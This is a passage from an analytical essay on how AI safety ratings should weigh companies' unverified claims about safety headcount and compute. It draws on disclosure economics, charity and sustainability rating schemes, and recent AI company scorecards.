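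A rater that gives full credit also avoids guessing how much each company exaggerates. Publishing a lower headcount than a company stated would in effect accuse the company of misleading people, and the company could reasonably ask for proof. The rater can more easily defend accepting the number and stating clearly that nobody has checked it.

The rule also gives companies a reason to disclose. If a rater gives no credit without proof, a company that can't prove its headcount gains nothing by stating it and may prefer to keep quiet. The institute encourages disclosure by making survey participation one of its ten indicators for information sharing. But a company can participate without answering everything. Google DeepMind counts as a respondent though it has no published answer on safety staff, and Z.ai skipped the section on whistleblowing.

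Finally, a public statement gives people something to hold the company to. Fortune's sources could compare the Superalignment team's compute with a promised 20 percent only because OpenAI had published the figure. Former employees can dispute a published number, and some false statements carry legal penalties. This is a good reason to publish company claims, but a rater could do so without giving them full credit. Someone also has to go back and compare the figures. The institute printed different headcounts for Z.ai in consecutive editions, but the 2026 grading sheet for reviewers listed only the newer one.

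### Why disclosure can work without a checker

Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain when voluntary disclosure works. In their models, sellers know more about their product than buyers do, and can stay silent but can't get away with a false statement. Buyers know this and suspect that a silent seller has something to hide, so even sellers of mediocre products choose to disclose.

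Suppose five AI companies have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 safety staff. The rater knows the numbers but not which company has which. If all of them stay silent, the rater's best guess for each is the average, 30. The companies with 40 and 50 can do better by disclosing, so they do. The average for the remaining three is now 20, so the company with 30 discloses too. The average then falls to 15, so the company with 20 also discloses. Only the company with 10 has no reason to disclose, and by then the rater can work out its number. Economists call this unravelling.

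Giving full credit fails if companies can lie without risk. The company with 10 safety staff can claim 50, and the rater will believe it. If all five companies claim 50, the rater learns nothing from their claims. If a company with 10 staff reports honestly while the others claim 50, it ranks last.

The risk of exposure does not have to be high to deter lying. Let *G* be what a company gains from an exaggeration that nobody discovers, *L* what it loses if somebody does, and *p* the probability of discovery. On average, exaggerating pays when

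(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a company would lose four times as much from being caught in a false claim as it could gain from making one, a 20 percent chance of being caught is enough to remove the incentive to lie. A company that reported twice as many safety staff as it had might well face that chance, because many of its employees would know. Far fewer people see how it divides its chips between safety and other work, so giving full credit is riskier for claims about compute than for claims about headcount.

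The formula is less reassuring about exaggerations that aren't strictly false. If a company counts its whole post-training team as safety staff, nobody can catch it in a lie, because "safety staff" has no fixed definition. In that case *p* is close to zero for headcounts too.

Unravelling also requires the audience to be suspicious of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed it. Players with low numbers often said nothing, and their partners tended to guess too high.

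When marking whistleblowing policies, the institute gives zero points if it finds no information. It has no such rule for safety headcounts. The companies with the three highest overall grades in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all left the number out. They may well deserve those places for other reasons, but the results give little sign that a company would lower its grade by withholding its headcount.

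### Charities and their spending shares

Charity ratings have relied on self-reported spending for longer. Most sizeable American charities report how they divide their spending between programmes, management and fundraising on a yearly tax form, Form 990. Charity Navigator, which published its first ratings in 2002, used these forms to calculate measures such as the share of spending that went to programmes. This share resembles the share of compute that an AI company devotes to safety, because both look better when higher and both depend on how the organisation labels its costs.

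A charity that spends $10 million a year, including $3 million on management and fundraising, has a programme share of 70 percent. If it relabels $1 million of fundraising letters as public education because they also contain some health advice, its programme share rises to 80 percent, even though it is doing the same things as before.

Several studies found that charities' reported costs were often wrong. *Getting What We Pay For* (Wing and Hager, 2004) reported that 37 percent of non-profits with at least $50,000 in private contributions declared no fundraising costs. It is hard to believe that so many raised money for free, though some may have relied on volunteers. About one in eight charities declared no management costs. *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) used audited accounts and other evidence to investigate the zeros, and concluded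 that misreporting explained at least some of them.

Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2008) ran an especially direct test in *Misreporting Fundraising*. They compared charities' tax forms with the reports that some states require on the charities' telemarketing campaigns, in which hired callers ask the public for donations. They found that charities often failed to report the costs of these campaigns properly.

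These studies don't prove that ratings caused the misreporting. The zeros that Wing and Hager counted come from tax forms for 2000, before Charity Navigator had rated anyone. Donors and older watchdogs already favoured charities with low overheads, and some charities may have misunderstood the form. But whatever the cause, a rater who accepts the figures makes a charity that reports its fundraising costs correctly look worse than one that leaves them out.

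Misreporting was common among charities even though they fill in a standard form with defined categories, and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. AI companies answer a voluntary survey and decide for themselves who counts as safety staff. They attract more scrutiny than the average charity, since the Index covers only nine of them and journalists follow most of them closely. But researchers could find the charities' errors because they had a second set of records, such as audited accounts or telemarketing reports. Outsiders have no comparable records for Z.ai's safety headcount or for any company's safety compute.

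## Discounted credit: counting an unchecked claim for part of its value

A company's claim about its safety staff or compute should raise a rater's estimate of its safety work even if nobody outside can check it, because companies that do a lot of safety work are more likely to announce it than companies that do little. But some companies would make the claim whether or not it was true, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed fact. On this argument, an unchecked claim should earn partial credit.

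### A discount from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how likely an unchecked claim is to be true. Suppose there are 100 AI companies and 30 of them give at least 10 percent of their compute to safety. Of those 30, 90 percent say so, which makes 27 true claims. Of the other 70, 30 percent say the same, which makes 21 false claims. A rater who can't tell the 48 claims apart should give each one a probability of 27/48, or about 0.56, of being true.

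In general, let *r* be the share of companies that really do what they might claim, *t* the share of those that say so, and *f* the share of the others that say so too. The probability that a claim is true is then

*r* × *t* / (*r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

Now suppose the company has a poor record, and that companies like it make the claim 60 percent of the time when it is false. There are then 42 false claims alongside the 27 true ones, so the probability that the claim is true falls to 27/69, or 0.39, not far above the 0.30 the rater assumed before the company made the claim.

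The false-claim rate *f* also affects what the rater should think of companies that say nothing:

| False-claim rate (*f*) | Probability if the company makes the claim | Probability if it says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At a false-claim rate of 90 percent, companies make the claim equally often whether or not it is true, so it carries no information. A strict Bayesian would then give every company 0.30, including the silent ones. A company that makes the claim gains the difference between the probability given to companies that make it and the probability given to silent ones. That gain is 0.50 at a false-claim rate of 30 percent and 0.29 at 60 percent.

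The same probabilities can serve as the weight *w* for a headcount. The company from the earlier example, with 40 of its claimed 100 safety staff confirmed, is credited with 40 + 0.56 × 60, or about 74 staff. With the poor record, it is credited with about 63. These figures assume that either all of the 60 unconfirmed staff exist or none do. If companies that exaggerate typically have half of the unconfirmed staff they claim, the first figure rises from 74 to about 87. A rater therefore has to estimate how much companies exaggerate as well as how often.

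Discounting gives every claim the wrong score, even when the total is right. Of the 48 companies in the first example, 27 deserve full credit and 21 deserve none, but the rater gives each one 0.56, for a correct total of 27.

Whether discounting is better than full credit depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one. If harm is proportional to the error, full credit does slightly better, with an average error of 0.44 against 0.49 for discounting. If harm grows with the square of the error, so that one error of 1 is as bad as four errors of one half, discounting does much better, with an average squared error of 0.25 against 0.44 for full credit. The Bayesian argument for partial credit therefore also assumes that large errors are disproportionately bad. That seems reasonable for a ranking, where one large error can move a company past several competitors.

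### What should move the discount

Most of what a rater can observe about a claim bears on the false-claim rate. Almost any company can say it "devotes significant resources to safety", so the statement is nearly as common among companies that don't as among those that do. A company that says 84 full-time equivalents worked in four named teams on 1 June takes a bigger risk if that is untrue, because the four team leaders would all know, so specific claims deserve a smaller discount. But the detail has to concern something that matters. A compute share of 11.3 percent is close to meaningless if the company hasn't defined safety work or given the denominator.

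A company's past accuracy matters too, although the evidence is usually thin. To estimate how often the company makes false claims, a rater needs past occasions when the flattering answer would have been false and somebody later found out the truth. If the company gave the flattering answer on three of five such occasions, its false-claim rate is 60 percent, but five cases are too few to rely on. One common compromise is to add imaginary cases at the industry average. Adding ten at 30 percent gives 6 false claims in 15 cases, or 40 percent. The company's new claim is then true with probability 0.49, compared with 0.56 using the industry average alone and 0.39 using the company's record alone. The number of imaginary cases is a judgement, and a rater who trusted the record more would add fewer.

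The consequences of being caught in a false claim depend largely on where the company makes it. An executive who gives investors a false headcount in a formal filing may face a lawsuit, but one who gives the same number in a voluntary survey mostly risks embarrassment. A rater could reasonably discount the survey answer more, even if the wording is identical. Headcounts also deserve a smaller discount than compute shares because a false headcount is more likely to be caught.

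A statement that hurts the company making it needs little or no discount. OpenAI, for example, answered that it was still implementing its safety framework, and it had no obvious reason to invent that. If only 3 percent of companies would make such an admission falsely, the probability that it is true is 0.93 under the earlier assumptions. However, the rater has to consider other audiences, because a small safety team looks bad in a safety rating but may look good to an investor who wants a lean company. Some companies may also admit to a minor fault to make their other answers more believable.

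### Why a rater may want to discount more than the evidence suggests

The rate of false claims depends partly on the rater, because companies have more reason to exaggerate when an unverified claim earns more credit. The discussion so far has treated that rate as fixed.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem in general. Their examples are search engines ranking websites that tune their text to rank higher, and colleges judging students who study to the test. In their model, somebody assigns scores using data that the scored parties can inflate. The parties differ in their true quality and in their "gaming ability", which covers how easily they can inflate the data and how much they want to. Applied to safety claims, the model is:

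claim = true amount + *m* × *w* × gaming ability

score = *w* × claim + a constant

Here *w* is again the rater's weight, now applied to the whole claim, and *m* measures how easy this kind of claim is to inflate. Substituting the first line into the second gives

score = *w* × true amount + *m* × *w*² × gaming ability + a constant.

Lowering the weight reduces the credit for gaming more than the credit for real safety work, because the first is proportional to the square of the weight and the second to the weight itself. Suppose two companies each have 50 safety staff, one with a gaming ability of 40 and the other with none, and *m* is 1. At a weight of 1, the gaming company claims 90 people and scores 40 points more than the other. At a weight of 0.6, it claims 74 and its undeserved lead falls to 14.4 points, a cut of 64 percent. A genuine difference of 40 staff between two honest companies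 would fall from 40 points to 24, a cut of only 40 percent.

The rater can't lower the weight forever, because at zero it ignores the claims altogether. Frankel and Kartik work out the best weight for a simple case in which true amounts and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated. Putting their weights into their formula for the average squared error gives the following, on a scale where ignoring the claims produces an error of 1:

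| Weight on claims | Error because claims are inflated | Error because the rater uses them badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expects no gaming) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (matches what the claims are worth) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best weight) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignores claims) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A rater who takes claims at face value does no better here than one who ignores them, even if she corrects for the average exaggeration. If she re-estimates what the claims are worth and lowers their weight, companies exaggerate less, so she has to re-estimate again. She can stop at a weight of 0.68, the Bayesian discount after companies have adapted, because that weight matches the evidence companies produce in response to it.

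Frankel and Kartik prove that the rater can do better still by announcing a lower weight in advance and keeping to it. At 0.68 she is already using the claims as well as possible, so a slightly lower weight makes her use of them almost no worse. But even a small cut makes companies inflate their claims noticeably less. The total error is lowest at a weight of 0.59.

Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes some discipline. Once companies have answered, the rater would want to raise it to 0.74, because their claims are better evidence than the lower weight implies. If companies expect her to raise it, they will exaggerate more, and she will lose the benefit of the lower weight.

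The extra discount from committing in advance is modest. When true amounts and gaming abilities are unrelated, the best weight is at most about 21 percent below the weight that merely matches the evidence (0.68 is one example), however easy the claims are to inflate. Most of the discount therefore comes from recognising that companies exaggerate. But both weights fall towards zero as claims get easier to inflate, which is a problem for a category as easy to stretch as "safety staff".

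The result also assumes that the rater uses a linear formula, cares only about accuracy and can commit to the formula before companies respond. It assumes too that companies differ in their ability to game the rating, because if they all exaggerated by the same amount, the rater could subtract it. The classic signalling models don't have this loss of information. In them, higher-quality parties find it easier to send a stronger signal, so the rater can work out each party's true quality from its signal and has no reason to discount it.

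The best weight can even exceed 1 if companies with less safety work exaggerate most, which seems quite possible, and the exaggeration is mild. The companies' claims then differ less than the true amounts do, and a higher weight widens the differences again. The conclusion can also reverse if the rater values gaming ability itself. A safety rater might do so to some extent if the companies that care most about their safety score now are also the most likely to respond to pressure later.

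I doubt that any current safety rater has as much influence over company claims as the model assumes. Companies also talk about safety staff to impress recruits, customers and regulators, and would keep doing so if one non-profit halved the weight it gives those claims. Frankel and Kartik make a similar point about lending, that a single bank that underuses credit data in a competitive market only puts itself at a disadvantage. A rater whose weight barely affects what companies say should discount their claims by the ordinary Bayesian amount and no further.

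### Graded evidence in sustainability ratings

Organisations that rate companies on environmental and social matters have had to specify how much weaker evidence counts. GRESB, which scores property and infrastructure portfolios for investors, publishes the multipliers it uses for this. In its *Real Estate Scoring Document* (2025), many indicators require participants to upload evidence, which GRESB accepts, partially accepts or rejects. CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, scores companies' answers to an environmental questionnaire and limits the grade they can earn with unverified emissions data.

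| What the company reports | Evidence missing or rejected | Partly sufficient evidence | Fully sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRESB: policies, targets and similar items that require evidence | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| GRESB: outside review of environmental data | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| GRESB: building certifications | No credit | 0.3 or 0.6 | 1 |
| CDP: climate, by share of emissions verified | B at most | A− at most | A possible |

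One GRESB indicator, for example, gives up to 2 points for setting sustainability targets for staff. A participant whose answers would earn both points gets 1 if GRESB only partially accepts the evidence. In its infrastructure assessment, GRESB sets the multiplier to zero for rejected evidence, whatever the participant answered.

GRESB applies a multiplier of one half to evidence that meets only some of its requirements. A claim without evidence gets no credit where GRESB asks for evidence, but full credit where it doesn't, as with the question about who sits on a participant's sustainability committee. The AI Pluralism Index is a closer precedent for an unsupported headcount, because it gives half credit to dated self-declarations.

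GRESB applies no evidence multiplier to measured data on energy, emissions, water and waste. It scores these data, worth up to 32 of the 100 points, from what participants report about each building, with automatic checks for outliers. GRESB gives up to 5.5 more points, across four other indicators, for having the data reviewed or verified. A portfolio with excellent figures and no review can therefore earn 32 of those 37.5 points, or about 85 percent, so the discount for unchecked data, if we read it as one, is small.

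Building certificates also lose value with age. A certificate for how a building operates counts in full through the third year, for half in the fourth and for nothing from the fifth. GRESB similarly ignores evidence from previous years when it validates written answers. AI safety raters could easily borrow this idea, because a safety team that a company described two years ago may no longer exist.

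CDP relies more heavily on company statements. Its *Full Corporate Scoring Introduction 2024* (2024) explains that neither CDP nor its scoring partners verify individual responses. CDP grades companies from D− to A through four levels: disclosure, awareness, management and leadership. For climate, its *Climate Change Scoring Essential Criteria 2024* (2024) require no third-party verification at the lower levels, so a company can reach a B without it.

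To reach leadership level (A− or above), a company must have a third party verify 95 percent of its Scope 1 emissions (from its own operations) and 95 percent of its Scope 2 emissions (from the energy it buys), as well as emissions in at least one Scope 3 category (from elsewhere in its value chain). The A List requires verification of 100 percent of Scopes 1 and 2 and at least 70 percent of one Scope 3 category. Zevero, a climate software vendor, gives the same thresholds in its 2026 guide.

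According to CDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, internal verification doesn't count, but limited assurance earns the same points as the more demanding "reasonable" assurance. CDP also refuses full points to companies that leave relevant sources out of their reported emissions, because the verified share would then be "meaningless". The same problem would arise with safety staff, because an auditor could confirm 100 percent of the people on a company's list without asking whether they work on safety.

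S&P Global's Corporate Sustainability Assessment also starts with what companies report about themselves in an online questionnaire. According to ADEC ESG's *A Guide to the S&P Corporate Sustainability Assessment (CSA)*, companies can keep some answers private but may have to submit internal documents to get full points for them.

These schemes show that graded credit can work at scale, with thresholds and fractions that participants can read beforehand. They are weaker evidence that the fractions are right. GRESB did not have to show that partly supported answers are true half the time, and the multiplier gives participants a reason to upload better documents whether or not that is so.

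### Arbitrary weights, inflated claims and charges of bias

A rater who gives discounted credit has to make up the discount, because nobody knows how many AI companies give 10 percent of their compute to safety, or how often the others would claim they did (the false-claim rate). If 10 percent of companies do and the false-claim rate is 60 percent, a claim is true with probability 0.14. If half of them do and the rate is 15 percent, the probability is 0.86. Both sets of guesses are defensible, so a rater can't use Bayes' rule to choose between a weight of one third and one half. The rule is more useful for comparing claims, because a lower false-claim rate always justifies a higher weight.

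However, giving a claim no credit or full credit also means choosing a weight, and as estimates, zero and one need stronger assumptions. A weight of one is accurate only if no company would make the claim falsely, and a weight of zero only if every company that makes it is lying. The rater can also show how much the choice of weight matters. Suppose one company has 50 confirmed safety staff and claims no others, while another claims 100, of whom the rater has confirmed 20. The second company's credit is 20 + 80*w*, so it moves ahead once the weight exceeds 0.375. If the rater publishes that threshold, readers who trust the second company less and would set a weight below it can rank the first company higher.

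Companies may cancel the discount by claiming more. If the rater counts unconfirmed safety staff at one half, a company with 40 can claim 80 and get credit for all 40. This would be unfair to a company that has 40 and claims 40, because it would get credit for only 20.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, companies exaggerate less when unchecked claims get less weight, because each invented employee earns less credit but is no easier to invent. The two views differ on what companies want. A company that weighs the downsides of exaggerating against the benefits behaves as in the model. A company that needs a particular grade, perhaps because its board has promised a B, may inflate its claims until it gets that grade, though its risk of exposure would grow as it did so.

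A cap deals with both kinds of company. CDP gives a company no more than a B if its emissions data are unverified, however good the data look. A safety rater could likewise limit the credit for unconfirmed staff to half the number of confirmed staff. A company with 40 confirmed people would then get credit for at most 20 more, whether it claimed 80 extra people or 800. The disadvantage is that a company whose large team is real but unconfirmed would hit the same limit.

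The charge of bias is harder to answer. If the rater weights one company's claims at 0.56 and another's at 0.39, the second company will ask why its word is worth less, and citing its record invites a long argument about that record. Companies that journalists investigate closely also tend to have more known errors. OpenAI's claims have attracted far more attention than Z.ai's, so a rater who simply counted exposed falsehoods would penalize OpenAI for being well covered. Dividing by the number of claims checked only partly corrects this, because reporters mostly check claims that already look doubtful. A new company with no record has to get the average discount even if it is perfectly honest.

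The best reply is to assign the weights to kinds of claim and publish them before any company answers the questionnaire. A rater might give no credit for a number that lacks a date or a definition, one-quarter credit for a number that has both, and half credit if a named executive also signs for it. A documented false claim in the previous three years would halve the weight for any company. The company with 40 confirmed staff out of 100 would then be credited with 70 if an executive signed, or 55 if it had also made a documented false claim in that period. It could dispute how the rater classified its claim without either side having to argue about whether it was lying.

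Publishing the schedule early also lets the rater commit to it, which Frankel and Kartik's extra discount requires. The sustainability raters commit only partly. GRESB fixes its multipliers in advance but scores some indicators against other participants, so nobody can calculate a full score beforehand. CDP publishes its scoring methodology but reserves the right to change the thresholds between levels until it releases the scores.

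Companies would learn to write their claims in whatever form earned the highest weight. If executives began signing numbers they hadn't checked, signatures would soon be weak evidence, and the rater would have to give signed claims less weight in the next edition. It would need some checked claims to detect the problem, and it would need to announce the change before sending out that edition's questionnaire.

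## Credit only with corroboration

Giving credit only for claims backed by evidence spares a rater from estimating how often companies exaggerate, but the rater still has to decide what counts as evidence. The AI Pluralism Index has unusually detailed rules for this, and a rater could apply most of them to claims about safety staff and compute.

### What the AI Pluralism Index accepts

Mushkani credits a practice only if it is observable, verifiable and consequential. A practice is observable if a public document or an outside evaluation shows it. A press release that leaves out scope, process and outcomes is not enough. The practice is verifiable if the document has a permanent address and a clear date and anyone can read it, which rules out material behind a paywall, login or confidentiality agreement. It is consequential if it changes who decides something, imposes a process or records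 a change.

Private assurances to the project team earn no credit. If a company told Mushkani in confidence that it had 200 safety staff, its score would not change, even if everyone on the project believed it. Commitments without statistics, methods or changes also earn no credit. When public claims conflict, the coders, who turn documents into scores, take the more conservative reading and log the discrepancy.

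The Index has one item close to a safety headcount, statistics on who works in the teams responsible for a system. In the longer version of the paper, Mushkani accepts these statistics only with category definitions, a denominator and a date. Z.ai's figure of "10+" safety staff has no denominator, so it would not be accepted. A compute share would have to meet the same conditions.

The Index makes an exception for some self-declarations. A company that declares that its product meets an accessibility standard, and specifies the versions and date, gets half credit, and an independent test earns the other half. Mushkani states this rule inconsistently, because another passage gives partial credit to claims that lack a scope or date. The stricter rule makes more sense, since otherwise a vague claim could earn as much as a precise one. Even under that rule, a dated and well-defined headcount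 might get half credit without any outside check, so the Index does not strictly limit credit to corroborated claims.

Mushkani's test also departs from the pure rule by accepting documents that companies write themselves, such as policies and release notes. This works well for many of the practices it covers. For example, a published complaints procedure is good evidence that the company has one. But a published list of 100 safety staff is much weaker evidence that 100 people work on safety, because the company could have inflated the list as easily as the number. A rater who wants corroboration of staff or compute therefore needs a stricter test.

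Mushkani also limits how much a large count can earn. For items such as the number of supported languages, a count *c* scores

log(1 + *c*) / log(1 + *c*ref), up to a maximum of 1,

where *c*ref is the 95th percentile among the organisations in that release. If the reference value for safety staff were 200, a company with 40 would score 0.70 and one with 100 would score 0.87. On a straight-line scale they would score 0.20 and 0.50. A company that inflates its headcount from 40 to 100 therefore gains 0.17 instead of 0.30, but a company that really has 100 also loses much of its lead.

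### Three scores from the same evidence

Suppose a rater has five indicators of safety resources: a headcount, a definition of safety staff, a compute share, a budget and the turnover of safety staff. The rater has confirmed one indicator at 1 and one at 0.5, and marks the other three Unknown. Mushkani's formulas give three scores:

| Score | Treatment of Unknown | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
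| Evidence | Counts as 0 | (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 | 0.30 |
| Known-only | Left out | (1 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Optimistic | Counts as 1 | (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 | 0.90 |

Coverage, the share of indicators with evidence, is 2/5, or 40 percent. The evidence score counts each unknown indicator as 0 and the optimistic score counts it as 1, so the gap between the two scores always equals 1 minus coverage, which here is 0.60.

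The evidence score gives credit only for what is corroborated. The optimistic score is more generous than full credit, because it gives full marks for an unknown indicator even if the company never claimed anything about it. Companies can raise their known-only score by hiding poor results. If the company in the example withdrew the document that earned 0.5, its known-only score would rise from 0.75 to 1, while its evidence score would fall from 0.30 to 0.20.

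Mushkani recommends the evidence score, together with a minimum level of coverage, for procurement and safety-critical uses. For research, Mushkani suggests the known-only score with the full interval from the evidence score to the optimistic score.

The evidence score also depends less on how coders handle missing evidence. Mushkani's general scoring scale gives a zero when there is no verifiable document, but the formulas treat missing evidence as Unknown. If a coder entered the three missing indicators as zeros, the evidence score would stay at 0.30, the other two scores would change to 0.30, and coverage would be 100 percent.

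### Low coverage and rankings

If the rater had confirmed all five of a rival's indicators at 0.5, the rival would score 0.50 on every measure. The company with 40 percent coverage would rank above it on the known-only score (0.75 to 0.50) and below it on the evidence score (0.30 to 0.50), so their order depends entirely on what the rater assumes about the three missing documents.

Coverage was low in Mushkani's pilot, which used evidence collected between May and September 2025, ranging from about 15 to 40 percent with a median near 18. OpenAI had the highest coverage and the highest known-only score, 0.32. Anthropic followed with a score of 0.20 and coverage of about 28 percent. Stability AI, Mistral AI and Google DeepMind scored between 0.15 and 0.17. Meta and Alibaba Cloud scored near 0.14, as did UNICEF's innovation office and the emissions tracker Climate TRACE. The Vietnamese developer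 VinAI scored 0.12.

None of these organisations certainly ranks above another. A company's evidence score can't exceed its coverage, and its optimistic score can't be lower than 100 percent minus its coverage. One company can therefore be sure to stay ahead of another, whatever the missing evidence would show, only if their coverages add up to more than 100 percent. No two organisations in the pilot could have a combined coverage of more than about 80 percent.

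OpenAI's lead may also be partly due to its coverage. A known-only score is meant to exclude missing evidence, but Mushkani averages it over four categories, and the formula divides by zero if a category has no evidence. A company with 0.60 in one category and no evidence in the other three would score 0.15 if the empty categories counted as zero and 0.60 if they were ignored. Mushkani describes the results as a baseline and not a definitive ranking, which seems right.

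### Promises kept off the scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman also built his scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), from public information. The July 2025 version gave safety research 14 percent of the total weight. Anthropic scored 68 percent there, Google DeepMind 56, OpenAI 37 and xAI zero. A company could double its safety staff without gaining a point in this category if the new people published nothing and helped nobody outside the company.

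Stein-Perlman kept a separate list of what companies had promised, which the post announcing it on AI Lab Watch described as "not connected to the scorecard". He still wanted companies to announce good actions, partly to get credit for them and partly to show that they were carrying them out. But the separation was not complete. A critic of the first scorecard complained that it gave points for voluntary commitments that companies could easily break.

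In 2023, fifteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator required. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

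For the commitment to advance AI safety research, Wang and colleagues gave companies the point for producing research or tools, regardless of how much they had spent. Twelve of the 16 companies got it, so the indicator did little to distinguish a company with a few papers from one with a large research programme.

Resources did matter for another indicator, which covered whether companies empowered their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content). To pass, a company had to name such a team and show that it had enough resources and authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, because of their teams' powers, such as a role in checks before a model's launch, and not because of a headcount or budget. Salesforce had funded staff to study trust and responsible AI, but the researchers found no evidence that this empowered a trust and safety team. OpenAI failed because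 the researchers found no relevant mention of such a team. Their assessment of OpenAI doesn't mention the 20 percent compute pledge.

Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, because they thought companies should control their own scores through what they publish. This makes comparisons fairer in one respect, because reporters investigate some companies much more than others. But it also excludes most of the evidence that could contradict a company. When a company's conduct conflicted with its good deeds, the researchers still gave the point. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A rater following Mushkani's conservative rule might well have withheld that credit.

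### Cheap talk

The strongest theoretical argument for ignoring unsupported claims comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the paper that founded the study of cheap talk. A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, isn't bound by it, and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel asked how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker wants them to believe something false.

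Suppose the share of a company's compute that goes to safety is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 percent, and every company wants the rater to believe a figure 2 percentage points above the truth. Companies can't credibly report exact figures, because if the rater believed them, each would add 2 points.

Companies can credibly say "low" or "high" if everyone understands "low" to mean below 6 percent. The rater then assumes 3 percent for a company that says "low" and 13 percent for one that says "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A company at exactly 6 percent wants the rater to believe 8, which is equally far from 3 and 13, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. A company at 5 percent wants the rater to believe 7, which is closer to 3, so it honestly says "low". The rater can learn only which of the two ranges a company is in.

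If companies want the rater to believe a figure 5 or more points above the truth, the rater can't learn anything even from these two words. Most companies in a safety rating probably want the highest grade available, whatever the truth is. Those companies would all have reason to make any statement that raised the grade, so the rater would learn nothing from it and should give it no weight.

Companies' descriptions of their progress on the White House commitments show some sign of this. Salesforce took credit for a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws, but Wang and colleagues found no statement that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers required sharing beyond what was already public. Each company read a loose commitment in the way that suited it, which does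 not necessarily mean that either lied.

But companies can't always make false resourcing claims without risk, since employees can expose a false headcount if it is precise. The argument for giving claims zero weight is strongest for compute shares and for headcounts published without a definition of safety work.

### A reason to supply proof

Withholding credit also gives honest companies a reason to prove what they say. Take the company that claims 100 safety staff, of whom the rater has confirmed 40. If it proves that the other 60 exist, its credit rises by

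60 × (1 − *w*),

where *w* is the weight the rater gives to unconfirmed staff. The gain is 60 under corroboration-only credit, 30 if unconfirmed staff count for half, and nothing under full credit. If an audit is worth the trouble to the company only for a gain of 40 or more, half credit is already too generous to bring one about. A company that invented the 60 people gains nothing from an honest audit under any of these rules.

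Mushkani hopes that the AI Pluralism Index will change companies' incentives in this way, but has not tested whether it does. Better evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led rating that Wang and colleagues took as a model for their method. It uses 100 indicators to score how much AI developers disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and each developer disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average.

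This suggests that companies will publish more when a rater gives credit for it, although the researchers had also changed which developers they scored and how they collected the information. The average then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, which used revised indicators. Most of what the developers supplied was their own account of themselves, which is much easier to get from a company than permission for an outsider to count its chips.

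A company can respond to the incentive only if it can prove its claim. If no auditor has agreed on how to measure the share of compute used for safety, every company, honest or not, gets zero for it. The indicator then doesn't affect the ranking or give companies a reason to act. A rater who uses this rule should therefore tell companies beforehand what proof would be enough.

### Paperwork, size and secrecy

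The rule can end up measuring how well a company documents its work. Mushkani accepts that companies could game the AI Pluralism Index by publishing documents without changing their practice, and tries to limit this by requiring dates and crediting outside audits. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the safety research point for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had certainly published safety research as well, so it probably deserved the point, but the example shows how easily a rater can credit a policy in place of research.

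Judging documents is also partly subjective. In the White House study, two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, choosing between two possible answers. They disagreed on 117 combinations, almost a quarter, and the team then settled the final scores by discussion.

Large companies have an advantage because proof has fixed costs. If an audit of safety staff costs $200,000, a company with 1,000 of them pays $200 per person, and a company with 10 pays $20,000. Mushkani also warns that the AI Pluralism Index may favour well-resourced organisations and those that publish in English.

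The White House results fit this worry, though not perfectly. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, averaged 74 percent, against 41 for the other ten companies. Part of the gap came from membership itself, which helped companies earn two points for sharing information, but without those points the members would still have led by about 27 percentage points. Apple, however, came last despite being larger than almost any other company in the study, perhaps partly because it had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff. A company's willingness to publish may matter more than its size, and some members may have done more to keep their commitments.

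Secrecy is the most serious problem because a company can have good reasons for it. The clearest case in the White House study is the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. In their detailed results, ten of the 16 companies got zero on this commitment, though some of them may have had strong security that they didn't describe.

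One decision about missing evidence also changes the average for this commitment, which is 17 percent in the study's summary and 23 percent in its detailed results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the detailed results because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't build frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero gives the lower figure.

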